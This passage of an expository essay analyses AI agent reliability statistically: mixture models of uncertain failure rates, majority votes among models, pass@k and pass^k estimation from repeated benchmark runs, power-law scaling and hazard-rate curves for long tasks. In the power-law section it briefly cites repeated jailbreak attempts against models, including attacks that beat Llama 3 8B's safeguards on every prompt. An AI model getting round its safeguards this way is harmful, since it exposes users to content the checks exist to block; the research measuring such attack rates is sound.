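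$$m \;\le\; P(\text{at least one failure in } n) \;\le\; 1-(1-m)^n.$$

The lower limit applies when the system has probability m of being one that always fails and probability 1 − m of being one that never fails. For the refund agent, the limits are 1.09% and 66.6%. Using the mean is therefore safe for estimating the risk of a first failure, but it can overstate that risk about sixtyfold.

An exaggeration of that size can rank two systems in the wrong order. In an example from Strigini and Wright, one system has a failure rate very close to one in 10,000 and survives 1,000 uses with probability 0.905. Another has a mean rate of one in 100, but nearly all of that comes from a small chance that it always fails, so it survives with probability close to 0.99. The second system's mean failure rate is 100 times higher, yet it is almost 10 times less likely to fail during the 1,000 uses. As a rough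 rule, a lower mean guarantees a lower chance of failure only while the number of uses is below the ratio of the two means.

Strigini and Wright also show that spreading probability towards lower and higher failure rates, while keeping the mean the same, always reduces the chance of a failure over two or more uses. For a given mean, the variance alone does not determine that chance. The beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the refund agent's two levels (a = 0.122, b = 11.1) puts the chance of a failure in 100 uses at about 25%.

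### Every trial fails

The probability that k given trials all fail is

$$\mathbb{E}[p^k],$$

and here the spread works in the other direction. For three refund requests,

$$0.9 \times 0.001^3 + 0.1 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.0001,$$

or 1 in 10,000. The plug-in prediction is 0.0109³, about 1.3 in a million, so the mixture's figure is some 77 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the bad level: there is one chance in ten that the agent is bad, and a bad agent fails three times running with probability one in 1,000. (The same average taken over success rates gives pass^k, a benchmark measure of whether all k attempts at a task succeed.)

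After 50 clean trials, the weight on the bad level falls to 0.06%, and the mixture and the plug-in nearly agree on the probability of at least one failure in 100, which is 9.6% under the mixture and 10.1% under the plug-in. But the probability of three failures out of three is about 6 in 10 million under the mixture and 1.2 in a billion under the plug-in, so the ratio between them has grown from 77 to about 500. Both probabilities are now tiny, but anyone who uses the plug-in to rule out three failures coinciding underestimates that risk by a factor of about 500.

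### The number of failures

The expected number of failures in n uses is nm, whatever the spread. For the refund agent it is 1.09 in 100.

The variance has two sources. At a fixed rate p, the number of failures K is binomial with variance np(1 − p), and its mean np also moves as p varies. Write v for the variance of p. Adding the average of the first to the variance of the second gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(K) = \mathbb{E}[np(1-p)] + \operatorname{Var}(np) = n(m - m^2 - v) + n^2 v,$$

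which rearranges to

$$\operatorname{Var}(K) = nm(1-m) + n(n-1)v.$$

The first term is the binomial variance at the mean rate, and the second is the excess. For the refund agent, v is 0.000882, so over 100 uses the binomial term is 1.08 and the excess is 8.73. The standard deviation is 3.1 failures, whereas it would be 1.0 with the binomial term alone.

The excess variance is zero for a single use and grows roughly with the square of n. When the rate is known, the fraction of uses that fail converges to it as n grows, but when the uses share an unknown rate, the standard deviation of that fraction never falls below √v, about 3 percentage points here, until someone updates on the results.

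The whole distribution changes shape, not just its width:

| Failures in 100 uses | Mixture | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18.6% | 66.6% |
| At least 2 | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| At least 3 | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| At least 5 | 9.8% | 0.5% |
| At least 10 | 5.5% | 0.00002% |

Suppose the company's staff can correct up to four mishandled refunds per 100 without falling behind. Their chance of falling behind is 1 in 200 under the plug-in prediction and about 1 in 10 under the mixture.

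The mixture can look better in the first row and much worse in the last because both columns have the same expected number of failures. If the chance of any failure is lower but the expected number is the same, there must be more failures on average when any occur. If the refund agent fails at least once in 100 uses, it fails 5.9 times on average under the mixture and 1.6 times under the plug-in.

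A theorem by the statistician Moshe Shaked makes the pattern general. *Moment-Based Oscillation Properties of Mixture Models* (Lindsay and Roeder, 1997) states it for a family that includes the binomial and Poisson distributions. In this family, a mixture gives more probability to both ends of the range, and less to the middle, than a single-rate model with the same mean. In the refund example, the mixture makes each count from one to five failures less likely and every other count more likely. So there can be no general rule for whether a mixture raises or lowers the probability of "exactly four failures" or "at least four", and Strigini and Wright confirm that the plug-in is neither an upper nor a lower bound on these probabilities.

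The same pattern can reveal a mixture in real counts. Lindsay and Roeder compare the yearly accident counts of 9,461 Belgian drivers with a mixture of two accident rates. The data have more weight than that model at both ends and in the middle, which suggests at least three rates.

### Shared and redrawn rates

All of these effects require the uses to share a rate. Suppose instead that each use draws its own rate from the mixing distribution, independently of the others. The probability of no failures is then a product of n separate averages,

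$$\mathbb{E}[1-p]\times\cdots\times\mathbb{E}[1-p] = (1-m)^n,$$

and the spread has dropped out. The number of failures is exactly binomial with rate m, so the plug-in column of the table is correct.

This describes the known mix of routine and foreign-currency requests. The mix has the same weights and failure rates as the agent of unknown quality, but the chance of at least one failure in 100 requests is 66.6% for the known mix and 18.6% for the unknown agent.

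Partial sharing gives answers in between. If the provider's setup is faulty on one day in ten, independently, and the company sends ten requests a day for ten days, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \left(\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^{10}]\right)^{10} \approx 54\%.$$

The variance of the count is 1.87, much closer to the binomial 1.08 than to the 9.81 for a rate shared by all 100.

The plug-in can also err in the opposite direction. If the 100 requests contain exactly 90 routine ones and 10 with a foreign currency, the chance of at least one failure rises slightly to 68%, and the variance falls to 0.99, because the mix no longer varies from batch to batch.

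Many of a provider's customers can share the same unknown failure rate. If 1,000 companies each use the same refund agent 100 times, the expected total is 1,090 failures. If a single unknown rate applies to all of them, the total will be about 100 with probability 0.9 and about 10,000 with probability 0.1, and adding customers does not diversify that risk.

### Backups and votes

A known mix of requests gives the plug-in answer for one agent because each new request brings a new rate. A backup changes this, since both agents have to answer the *same* request. Suppose the backup also fails on 0.1% of routine requests and 10% of those with a foreign currency, independently of the first agent on any given request. The probability that both fail is

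$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] = m^2 + v \approx 0.10\%.$$

Multiplying the two average rates gives 0.012%, about an eighth of that. The rate is redrawn between requests but shared between agents.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out at NASA for programs written separately to the same specification. They define the *intensity* θ(x) as the proportion of possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Programs chosen at random fail independently on any given input. But the probability that two programs both fail on a randomly chosen input is the variance of the intensity plus the square of its mean. Their failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never come up in practice. Having separate teams write the programs is not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates, even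 if the teams never communicate.

For a majority vote among three such programs with a perfect voter, the system fails with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3].$$

With the refund agent's mix of requests, a majority vote of three fails 0.28% of the time. Putting the average failure rate into the formula would give only 0.035%. Voting therefore reduces a single agent's failure rate of 1.09% by a factor of about 4, rather than 31. On inputs that more than half of the programs get wrong, voting makes failure more likely, because 3θ² − 2θ³ is larger than θ when θ is between 1/2 and 1.

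With redundancy, the plug-in prediction is also no longer guaranteed to be pessimistic. Suppose the assessor doesn't know the failure rate, which is the same for the agent and its backup on every request. The chance that both fail together at least once in 100 requests is then 6.3%, while the mean rate gives 1.2%. Strigini and Wright show that for two parallel components with uncertain rates, the prediction is guaranteed to be pessimistic only for systems so unreliable that their chance of getting through the period cannot exceed about 60%, and few people would build such systems.

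Tunctürk and colleagues tested a vote of this kind in their hazard-statement pipeline, which finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and reads the statements from images of it. For the reading step, they ran three models, GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, separately on the same saved pages. The system kept each hazard statement that a majority reported. An answer counted as correct only if its whole set of statements matched the agency's record.

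The researchers made 270 calls and excluded three because of server errors. No model failed on the substances with a single statement. The ranges below are again envelopes over priors and assume that 80% of future substances have several statements.

| Configuration | Failures on multi-statement substances | Range for failure probability | Range for ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05%–3.6% | 69%–99.5% |
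| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2%–12.6% | 26%–42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9%–37.7% | 0.9%–1.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6%–6.2% | 53%–70% |
| Vote, from its actual results | 1 of 70 | 1.2%–5.0% | 60%–89% |

The vote was clearly better than the two weaker models but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone, because the weaker two can outvote it. Someone who doesn't use the vote still has to pick one model, so the best model is the right comparison.

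The calculation behind the fourth row lets the voting step fail too. If it fails with probability θ_V and at least two agents fail with probability Φ, the system fails with probability

$$\theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\Phi.$$

Extra agents can reduce Φ but never θ_V. The table sets θ_V to 0.1%. At 5%, the vote's range becomes 8.3%–10.8%, and the vote loses most of its advantage over Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Tunctürk and colleagues also varied the dependence between agents by attributing a fraction of the strongest agent's failure probability to a cause that makes all three fail. Raising that fraction from zero to 100% moved the upper end of the vote's range only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The change was small because the strongest agent hardly ever failed, which left little failure probability to share. The setting also cannot represent inputs that are hard for the two weaker models but easy for GPT-5-mini. If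 all of Gemini's failures had fallen on runs where Qwen also failed, the vote would have failed on about 10% of the multi-statement runs, compared with the roughly 4% that independence implies.

If the models failed independently, about three joint failures would be expected, but the actual runs had none. This is weak evidence, as the researchers say. Gemini failed on one of the seven multi-statement substances and Qwen on three, and two such sets have a 4/7 probability of not overlapping by chance. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models. It missed one in a situation that the calculation did not include. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them omitted a statement.

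### When the mean is enough

If every failure costs the same and the costs add up, the mean failure rate is enough to make a decision. At $30 per mishandled refund, 100 uses of the refund agent cost $32.70 on average under any mixing distribution with a mean of 1.09%. The mean is also enough for deciding about the next use alone, or for approving a single system based on a pessimistic bound on its first failure.

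The mean failure rate is not enough when the damage depends on failures happening together, as with the overloaded staff or the backup, or when somebody has set a limit on the rate itself. Salako and Zhao consider the posterior probability that the failure rate is at or below a bound b, which is a different test from checking whether the mean is below b. With b = 1% and a uniform prior, the mean falls to 1% after 98 clean trials, but the probability that the rate exceeds 1% is still 37%. Getting that probability down to 5% takes 298 clean trials in total.

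Assessors often widen their uncertainty to be cautious, and Strigini and Wright criticise a nuclear-industry handbook for treating a larger variance as conservative. If the mean stays fixed, a wider distribution raises the predicted chance of a failure-free period, so an overconfident expert's estimate can be the more cautious one. But an expert who widens the range around a fixed median usually raises the mean. If the median failure rate is 1% and the standard deviation on the log-odds goes from zero to 1.5, the risk of failure on the next use rises from 1% to 2.6%, while the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses falls only from 63% to about 60%.

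A limit on the failure rate can also conflict with the goal of avoiding any failure. Suppose a buyer accepts only agents with at most a 5% probability of a failure rate above 1%. This rule accepts an agent known to fail at exactly 1% and rejects the untested refund agent, which has a 10% chance of being bad. Yet the refund agent has an 18.6% probability of failing at least once in the next 100 uses, compared with 63.4% for the other agent. If the first failure would end the deployment, the rule picks the wrong agent. If the agent would stay in use after a failure, the rule is easier to defend, because the probability of five or more failures in those 100 uses is 9.8% for the refund agent and 0.3% for the other.

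Strigini and Wright suspect that many decision-makers would reject the uncertain system even where a single failure is what matters. After an accident, an investigation may find that the system had a high failure rate all along, and the people who approved it will take the blame. Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first version had a design fault that made failure on its maiden flight certain. They argue that a fault with a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the rocket would have drawn much milder criticism, although a development process that occasionally produces a design that is certain to fail can have a better overall chance of success than one that reliably produces mediocre designs. Whether a regulator should give weight to that kind of regret is a value judgment that cannot be derived from the mixing distribution.

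## Measuring the spread with repeated runs

So far the mixing distribution has been an assumption. When it describes differences between tasks, testers can estimate it by running the agent several times on each task in a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Adding tasks provides different information from adding runs per task, so neither can make up for a shortage of the other.

Benchmarks usually count successes, so we write s = 1 − p for the success rate on a task. If the task is attempted k times, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, 1 − (1 − s)^k, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them succeed, s^k. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can check five attempts and keep a working one, while pass^k is useful to a customer who needs the agent to work every time.

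### What N runs per task can reveal

Suppose an agent scores 50% on a benchmark with one run per task. It may succeed half the time on every task, or it may always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest. One run per task cannot distinguish these cases, because in both the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on a randomly chosen task. With two runs per task, the results disagree on about half the tasks in the first case and on none in the second.

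The second run helps because it shows how often both runs succeed, which is the average of s². The average of s^j is called the *jth moment* of the mixing distribution. If C of the N runs on a task succeed, the share of all possible sets of j runs that contain only successes is an unbiased estimate of s^j, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\binom{C}{j}\Big/\binom{N}{j}\right] = \mathbb{E}[s^j], \qquad j = 1,\dots,N.$$

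With enough tasks, N runs on each therefore reveal the first N moments. They reveal nothing else. The probability of c successes is the average of

$$\binom{N}{c}s^c(1-s)^{N-c},$$

which is a polynomial of degree N in s, and its average depends only on those N moments. Two mixing distributions that share them produce the same counts, however many tasks the testers add.

Since pass^k is the kth moment, estimating it takes at least k runs per task unless the tester assumes a form for the distribution. The same is true of pass@k, which depends on the first k moments. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that with N runs per task, for every k above N, two distributions can have identical counts but different values of pass@k.

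A small example reproduces one of their constructions. Suppose success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 in one benchmark, while in a second, half the tasks have a success rate of 21.1% and the other half 78.9%. With three runs per task, both benchmarks give 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes equally often. But after 10 attempts per task, 9.1% of tasks remain unsolved in the first benchmark and 4.7% in the second. After 100 attempts, the figures are about 1% and 2 in 100 billion.

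One exception is when two runs on the same task never disagree. Every success rate must then be 0 or 1, so the mean determines the whole distribution. The theorem also assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a population. In a fixed list, each task has its own rate, which the tester can estimate separately, though only roughly from a few runs.

### The variance of a benchmark score

Repeated runs also affect the error bar on the average score, but less than one might expect. Suppose we draw M tasks independently from a population and run each N times. Let s be a task's success rate, and let μ and v be the mean and variance of s across the population. Let q be the population average of s(1 − s), the variance of a single run on a task with success rate s.

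If a task has success rate s, its observed pass rate over N runs has variance s(1 − s)/N. Averaging over M tasks divides the variance by M, so run noise contributes q/(NM) to the variance of the score. Even unlimited runs would leave the score equal to the average of M true success rates, which varies with the choice of tasks and has variance v/M. The total is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{v}{M} + \frac{q}{NM}.$$

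Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding runs per task reduces only the second. For a fixed total number of runs, a tester therefore gets the most precise estimate of the mean by running as many different tasks as possible once each. A tester who also wants to estimate the spread, or pass^k, has to run some tasks more than once, which makes the estimate of the mean less precise.

With one run per task, the formula reduces to μ(1 − μ)/M, because v + q always equals μ(1 − μ). The tester can then calculate a correct error bar for the mean but cannot tell how much of it comes from differences between tasks. With more runs per task, the variance of the observed pass rates estimates v + q/N. This overstates the differences between tasks because it includes run noise, so the tester estimates v by subtracting the average of ŝ(1 − ŝ)/(N − 1), where ŝ is a task's observed pass rate.

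Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and run each task 20 times. The mean score is 0.4825, with a standard error of 0.073. A tester who wrongly counts the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gets the same mean but a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value. Random variation between runs of the same task accounts for only 0.020, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from having just 20 tasks.

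Extra runs make the mistake worse. For this population, the formula gives a typical standard error of 0.068 with 20 runs per task and 0.065 with 100. The incorrect calculation gives 0.025 and 0.011, which greatly overstates the gain in precision.

The error bar of 0.020 is right if the tester only wants the agent's average on those 20 tasks, because the v/M term then disappears. The larger error bar applies to the agent's average over the population that the tasks came from.

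### Why observed pass rates overstate pass^k

Raising each task's observed pass rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. Sampling noise moves the observed rate above and below the true one, and s^k is convex in the pass rate s, so the bias follows from Jensen's inequality.

For example, suppose the true success rate is 50% and the tester makes two runs. The observed rate is 0%, 50% or 100%, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The square of the observed rate averages 37.5%, but the true pass^2 is 25%. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this estimate is equivalent to drawing k attempts from the observed runs with replacement, so it can count the same success several times.

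The unbiased estimate counts only sets of different runs:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

If 16 of 20 runs succeed, 28.2% of the possible sets of five runs contain only successes. This share is the estimate of pass^5, compared with 32.8% from 0.8^5. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of sets of k runs that contain only failures.

Using the benchmark's overall mean instead of separate rates for each task causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. If success rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across tasks, the true pass^5 is 16.7%. Raising the mean of 50% to the fifth power gives only 3.1%, because this leaves out the differences between tasks. Raising each task's observed rate to the fifth power gives 23.6% on average with 5 runs per task and 18.4% with 20, because noise makes the observed rates more spread out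 than the true ones.

### A model that became more consistent

These scores can show what kind of improvement a model has made. Milletarì and Kundu compare the base version of Qwen-3.8-27b, an open model from Alibaba, with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. They use 507 business tasks in five areas, with up to 40 runs per task.

| Area | Base success rate | Fine-tuned success rate | Gain and its standard error |
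|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 53.4% | 62.7% | 9.3 ± 1.1 points |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 8.6 ± 1.1 points |
| Consulting services | 45.7% | 54.5% | 8.8 ± 1.1 points |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% | 3.9 ± 0.8 points |
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% | 14.5 ± 1.2 points |

The success rates have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, much larger than those of the gains. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores, and most of the between-task variance cancels in the difference.

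The gain was clear for single attempts, but the differences in average pass@5 and pass@20 were not statistically significant, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at 20 attempts. Estimates of pass^k rose more noticeably. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that fine-tuning mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without greatly increasing the number it could solve at all. The data fit this conclusion, although a non-significant difference does not show that the number of solvable tasks stayed the same.

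The averages also hide losses on individual tasks. Across the five areas, the observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and did not change on 90. Many of these changes could be random variation between runs, since the 95% interval for the change excluded zero on only 164 tasks. A company that depends on a few tasks would still want to check whether those got worse.

### How exponential improvement becomes a power law

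If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability s, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − s)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. An average over many tasks can fall much more slowly. Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that on sets of maths problems, the negative logarithm of average pass@k follows a power law, falling roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. When few problems remain unsolved, this negative logarithm is close to the share of problems that are unsolved.

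Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the mixing distribution. They first confirmed the exponential pattern on individual tasks, using 128 maths problems and 159 harmful prompts from attempts to get past a model's safeguards. For the harmful prompts, a "success" means that the safeguards failed.

The beta distribution shows how the power law arises. Suppose the success rates across tasks have density s^(a−1)(1 − s)^(b−1)/B(a, b), where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is

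$$1-\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{B(a,b)}\int_0^1 s^{a-1}(1-s)^{b+k-1}\,ds = \frac{B(a,\,b+k)}{B(a,b)}.$$

The factor (1 − s)^k only changes b to b + k, so the integral is another beta constant. These constants can be written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, as B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). Substituting gives

$$1-\text{pass@}k = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(a+b+k)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a} \quad\text{for large } k.$$

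The last step is easiest to see when *a* is a whole number, because the second fraction is then 1 divided by a product of *a* factors, each close to *k* when *k* is large. In the uniform case, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the unsolved share is exactly 1/(*k* + 1). With *a* = 1/2, it takes four times as many attempts to halve the unsolved share.

After k attempts, the agent has probably solved the tasks with success rates well above 1/k, while those with rates well below 1/k mostly remain unsolved. Under a beta distribution, the share of tasks with success rates below 1/k is roughly proportional to k^(−a). Each task's chance of remaining unsolved still falls exponentially with k, but the average of these chances increasingly depends on tasks that the agent almost never solves. The same calculation, with success and failure swapped, produced the slow decline in the chance of a long clean record under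 beta priors.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of success rates behaves like a constant times s^(b−1) near zero, average pass@k follows a power law with exponent b. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. There is no power law if too few tasks have success rates near zero. Attacks on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, and the average curve for that model fell faster than any power law. If the agent can never solve some tasks, the unsolved share cannot fall below the share of those tasks.

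### Forecasting beyond the runs

If the power law depends on the mixing distribution, a tester might fit a distribution to a modest number of runs and use it to predict pass@k for much larger k. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on synthetic data with a known exponent. The relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the pass@k curve on logarithmic axes, and they report that the method still worked well when the fitted distribution had the wrong form.

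Singh and Singh object that the runs alone do not determine the exponent. They construct smooth distributions that give identical counts for N runs per task but have exponents of 1 and 2. Such a forecast therefore relies on an assumption about tasks with very low success rates, where the counts provide the least information. They don't reject these forecasts, but suggest judging them by how well they predict new runs.

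To see how much this matters in practice, they use published results with 10,000 attempts at each problem by Llama-3 models. They calculate every share of unsolved problems after 1,000 attempts that would be compatible with the counts from only 16 or 64 runs per problem:

| Problems and model size | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 runs | Range from 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09%–16.8% | 6.6%–6.8% |
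| Competition maths, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003%–7.6% | 3.1%–3.2% |
| School maths, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21%–0.48% | 0.21% |
| Programming contests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3%–77.5% | 71.3% |

The theorem rules out exact knowledge in most cases, but here 64 runs give a very narrow range. Sixteen runs can give a wide one, because a problem with a 0.5% success rate usually looks unsolvable in 16 attempts but is almost always solved at least once in 1,000. These ranges apply only if the tester knows the distribution of counts exactly, which would require unlimited problems. With 128 problems, a 95% interval for the first row typically extends from practically zero to 42%, though this interval is deliberately crude and uses only the share of problems with no successes in 16 runs.

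A fitted beta distribution can forecast badly even with 64 runs. For the school maths problems, it predicts that 0.001% will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The observed success rates give 0.21%, about 200 times as much. All of that 0.21% comes from one of the 127 problems, which the model solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and which has a 27% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000. The model's success rate on every other problem was above 20%, and a smooth curve fitted mainly to those 126 gives almost no probability to a problem this hard. On the other three sets, the beta forecast was too pessimistic by 6% to 43%.

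### Consistency across runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) used repeated runs to compare 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers set the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Outcomes still varied, and the researchers suggest possible causes such as rounding errors and changes in server load.

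Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2ŝ − 1)², where ŝ is the observed pass rate. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and it is low when successes and failures are evenly mixed. With the true success rates, the average would be 1 − 4q, so the measure is a rescaled version of the run noise in the variance formula. With only five runs, the measure is too high on average. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2.

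Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, which left a gap between pass@k and pass^k. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. The measure also gives high scores for consistent failure, which may explain part of the pattern. If the score is calculated from true success rates, a model that succeeds on 10% of runs must score at least 0.64, while one that succeeds on 50% can score anything from 0 to 1. Consistency should therefore be read alongside the success rate.

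The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. It used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the scoring key. A wrong key can make a task look unsolvable, and repeated runs would make that false result look more certain.

Repeated runs also provide no information about tasks outside the benchmark. The v/M term accounts for random variation in which tasks were sampled only if the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this may not hold for deliberately selected tasks or tasks that resemble each other.

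## Long tasks and falling hazard rates

A benchmark score gives a two-minute task and a two-day task equal weight. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so an average over all lengths is a poor guide to performance on a task of a particular length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, introduced a measure that accounts for length. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length here is the time skilled humans typically need, which is usually longer than the agent takes.

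The 50% horizon is one point on the curve of success probability against task length. A user who needs 99% reliability needs a different point, which depends on the curve's shape. If the failure rate varies between tasks, or the assessor is unsure of it, averaging over the possible rates changes that shape.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible curve. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next short stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that it is constant for each minute of human task time. If it is λ per minute, the probability of completing a task of t minutes is

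$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

The 50% horizon T is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The probability of success halves each time the task length increases by T, so it is 1/4 at 2T and 1/16 at 4T.

The reasoning is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The subtasks need not be equal in length, because under a constant hazard an hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is treated as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. If the model is right, agents are also bad at recovering from their mistakes.

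Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which have two parameters instead of one. He did not test this formally and said that someone should. With an exponential curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

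A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting earlier errors. Ord also pointed out that the human curve pools people of different ability, and that a pooled curve falls more slowly than an exponential even if each person has a constant hazard. He added in a footnote that the same could happen to an agent's curve if some tasks are harder per minute than others.

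### Mixing over hazards

To see how pooling changes the curve, suppose every task has its own constant hazard λ, and that λ varies between tasks according to the gamma distribution used earlier for failures per hour, with parameters a and b. The average success rate on tasks of length t is

$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{b^a\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}}{\Gamma(a)}\,d\lambda = \left(\frac{b}{b+t}\right)^a,$$

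because the factor e^(−λt) only changes b to b + t in the exponent. The hazard of this averaged curve is

$$-\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)} = \frac{a}{b+t}.$$

The hazard rate across all tasks starts at a/b, the mean of the individual hazards, and has halved by t = b, although no single task has a falling hazard. Runs on tasks with high hazards tend to fail early, so the runs still going at time t are increasingly on easy tasks. Among these survivors, λ follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b + t, whose mean, a/(b + t), is the overall hazard rate at time t. An assessor would make the same update after t minutes without a failure.

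For example, suppose half the tasks are easy, with a hazard of 0.2 per hour, and half are hard, with a hazard of 2 per hour. The average hazard starts at 1.1 per hour. After one hour, 86% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average hazard has fallen to 0.46. After two hours, 97% are on easy tasks, and the average hazard has fallen to 0.25.

For any mixing distribution, the hazard at time t is the mean of λ among the survivors, and its derivative is minus the variance of λ among them. When each task has a constant hazard, the mixture's hazard therefore never rises, and it is flat only if all the surviving tasks have the same λ. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) traces the idea to work by Proschan in 1963. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the example of radioactive isotopes. Each isotope decays at a constant rate,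 but a mixture of them decays more and more slowly.

When a = 1, the probability of success is b/(b + t), so the 50% horizon is b. At four times this horizon, the agent succeeds 1/5 of the time under the mixture, compared with 1/16 under a constant hazard with the same horizon. Below the horizon, the mixture gives the lower success rate because it includes hard tasks on which the agent fails quickly. At a tenth of the horizon, for example, the rate is 90.9% under the mixture and 93.3% under the constant hazard.

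### Which success curves are mixtures

METR's own curve is the *log-logistic*,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta},$$

where h is the 50% horizon and β is a slope that controls how quickly success falls. With β = 1 this is the gamma mixture with a = 1 and b = h. Horizons of 59 and 15 minutes correspond to a slope of almost exactly 1, so the curve METR fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was practically identical to an average of Ord's exponential curves.

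The *Weibull* curve is the usual next step in survival analysis after a constant hazard. It has the form

$$S(t) = e^{-(ct)^k},$$

and its hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). The hazard is constant if the shape k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1.

Every Weibull curve with k up to 1 is also a mixture of exponentials, as *A note on mixture representations for the Linnik and Mittag-Leffler distributions* (2015) shows. For k = 1 the curve is itself exponential. For smaller k, the proof uses a positive *stable* random variable Z, which has the property, given for example in *Convergence of a Critical Multitype Branching Particle System* (2026), that

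$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-sZ}] = e^{-s^k}.$$

Setting s = ct turns the right-hand side into the Weibull curve and the left-hand side into an average of exponential curves, each with a constant hazard cZ.

The log-logistic takes one more step. If Y is an exponential random variable with mean 1, the average of e^(−Yx) is 1/(1 + x). With x = (t/h)^β this becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta} = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-Y(t/h)^\beta}\right].$$

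For each value of Y, the expression inside the brackets is a Weibull curve with shape β. If β is at most 1, that curve is a mixture of exponentials, and so is an average of such curves. If β is greater than 1, neither the Weibull nor the log-logistic is a mixture of exponentials, because their hazards start at zero and rise.

### Hamilton's reanalysis

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull and log-logistic curves to METR's results, separately for each model and for the human testers. He compared the fits with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and checked them with a hierarchical Bayesian model. He also refitted the curves to resampled data to see how uncertain the estimates of k were.

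The estimated k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had much lower hazards overall, but k showed no clear relation to capability. After Hamilton added newer data in early February, the hazard scale for GPT-5 and Claude Opus was similar to that of humans, but the human k was still lower.

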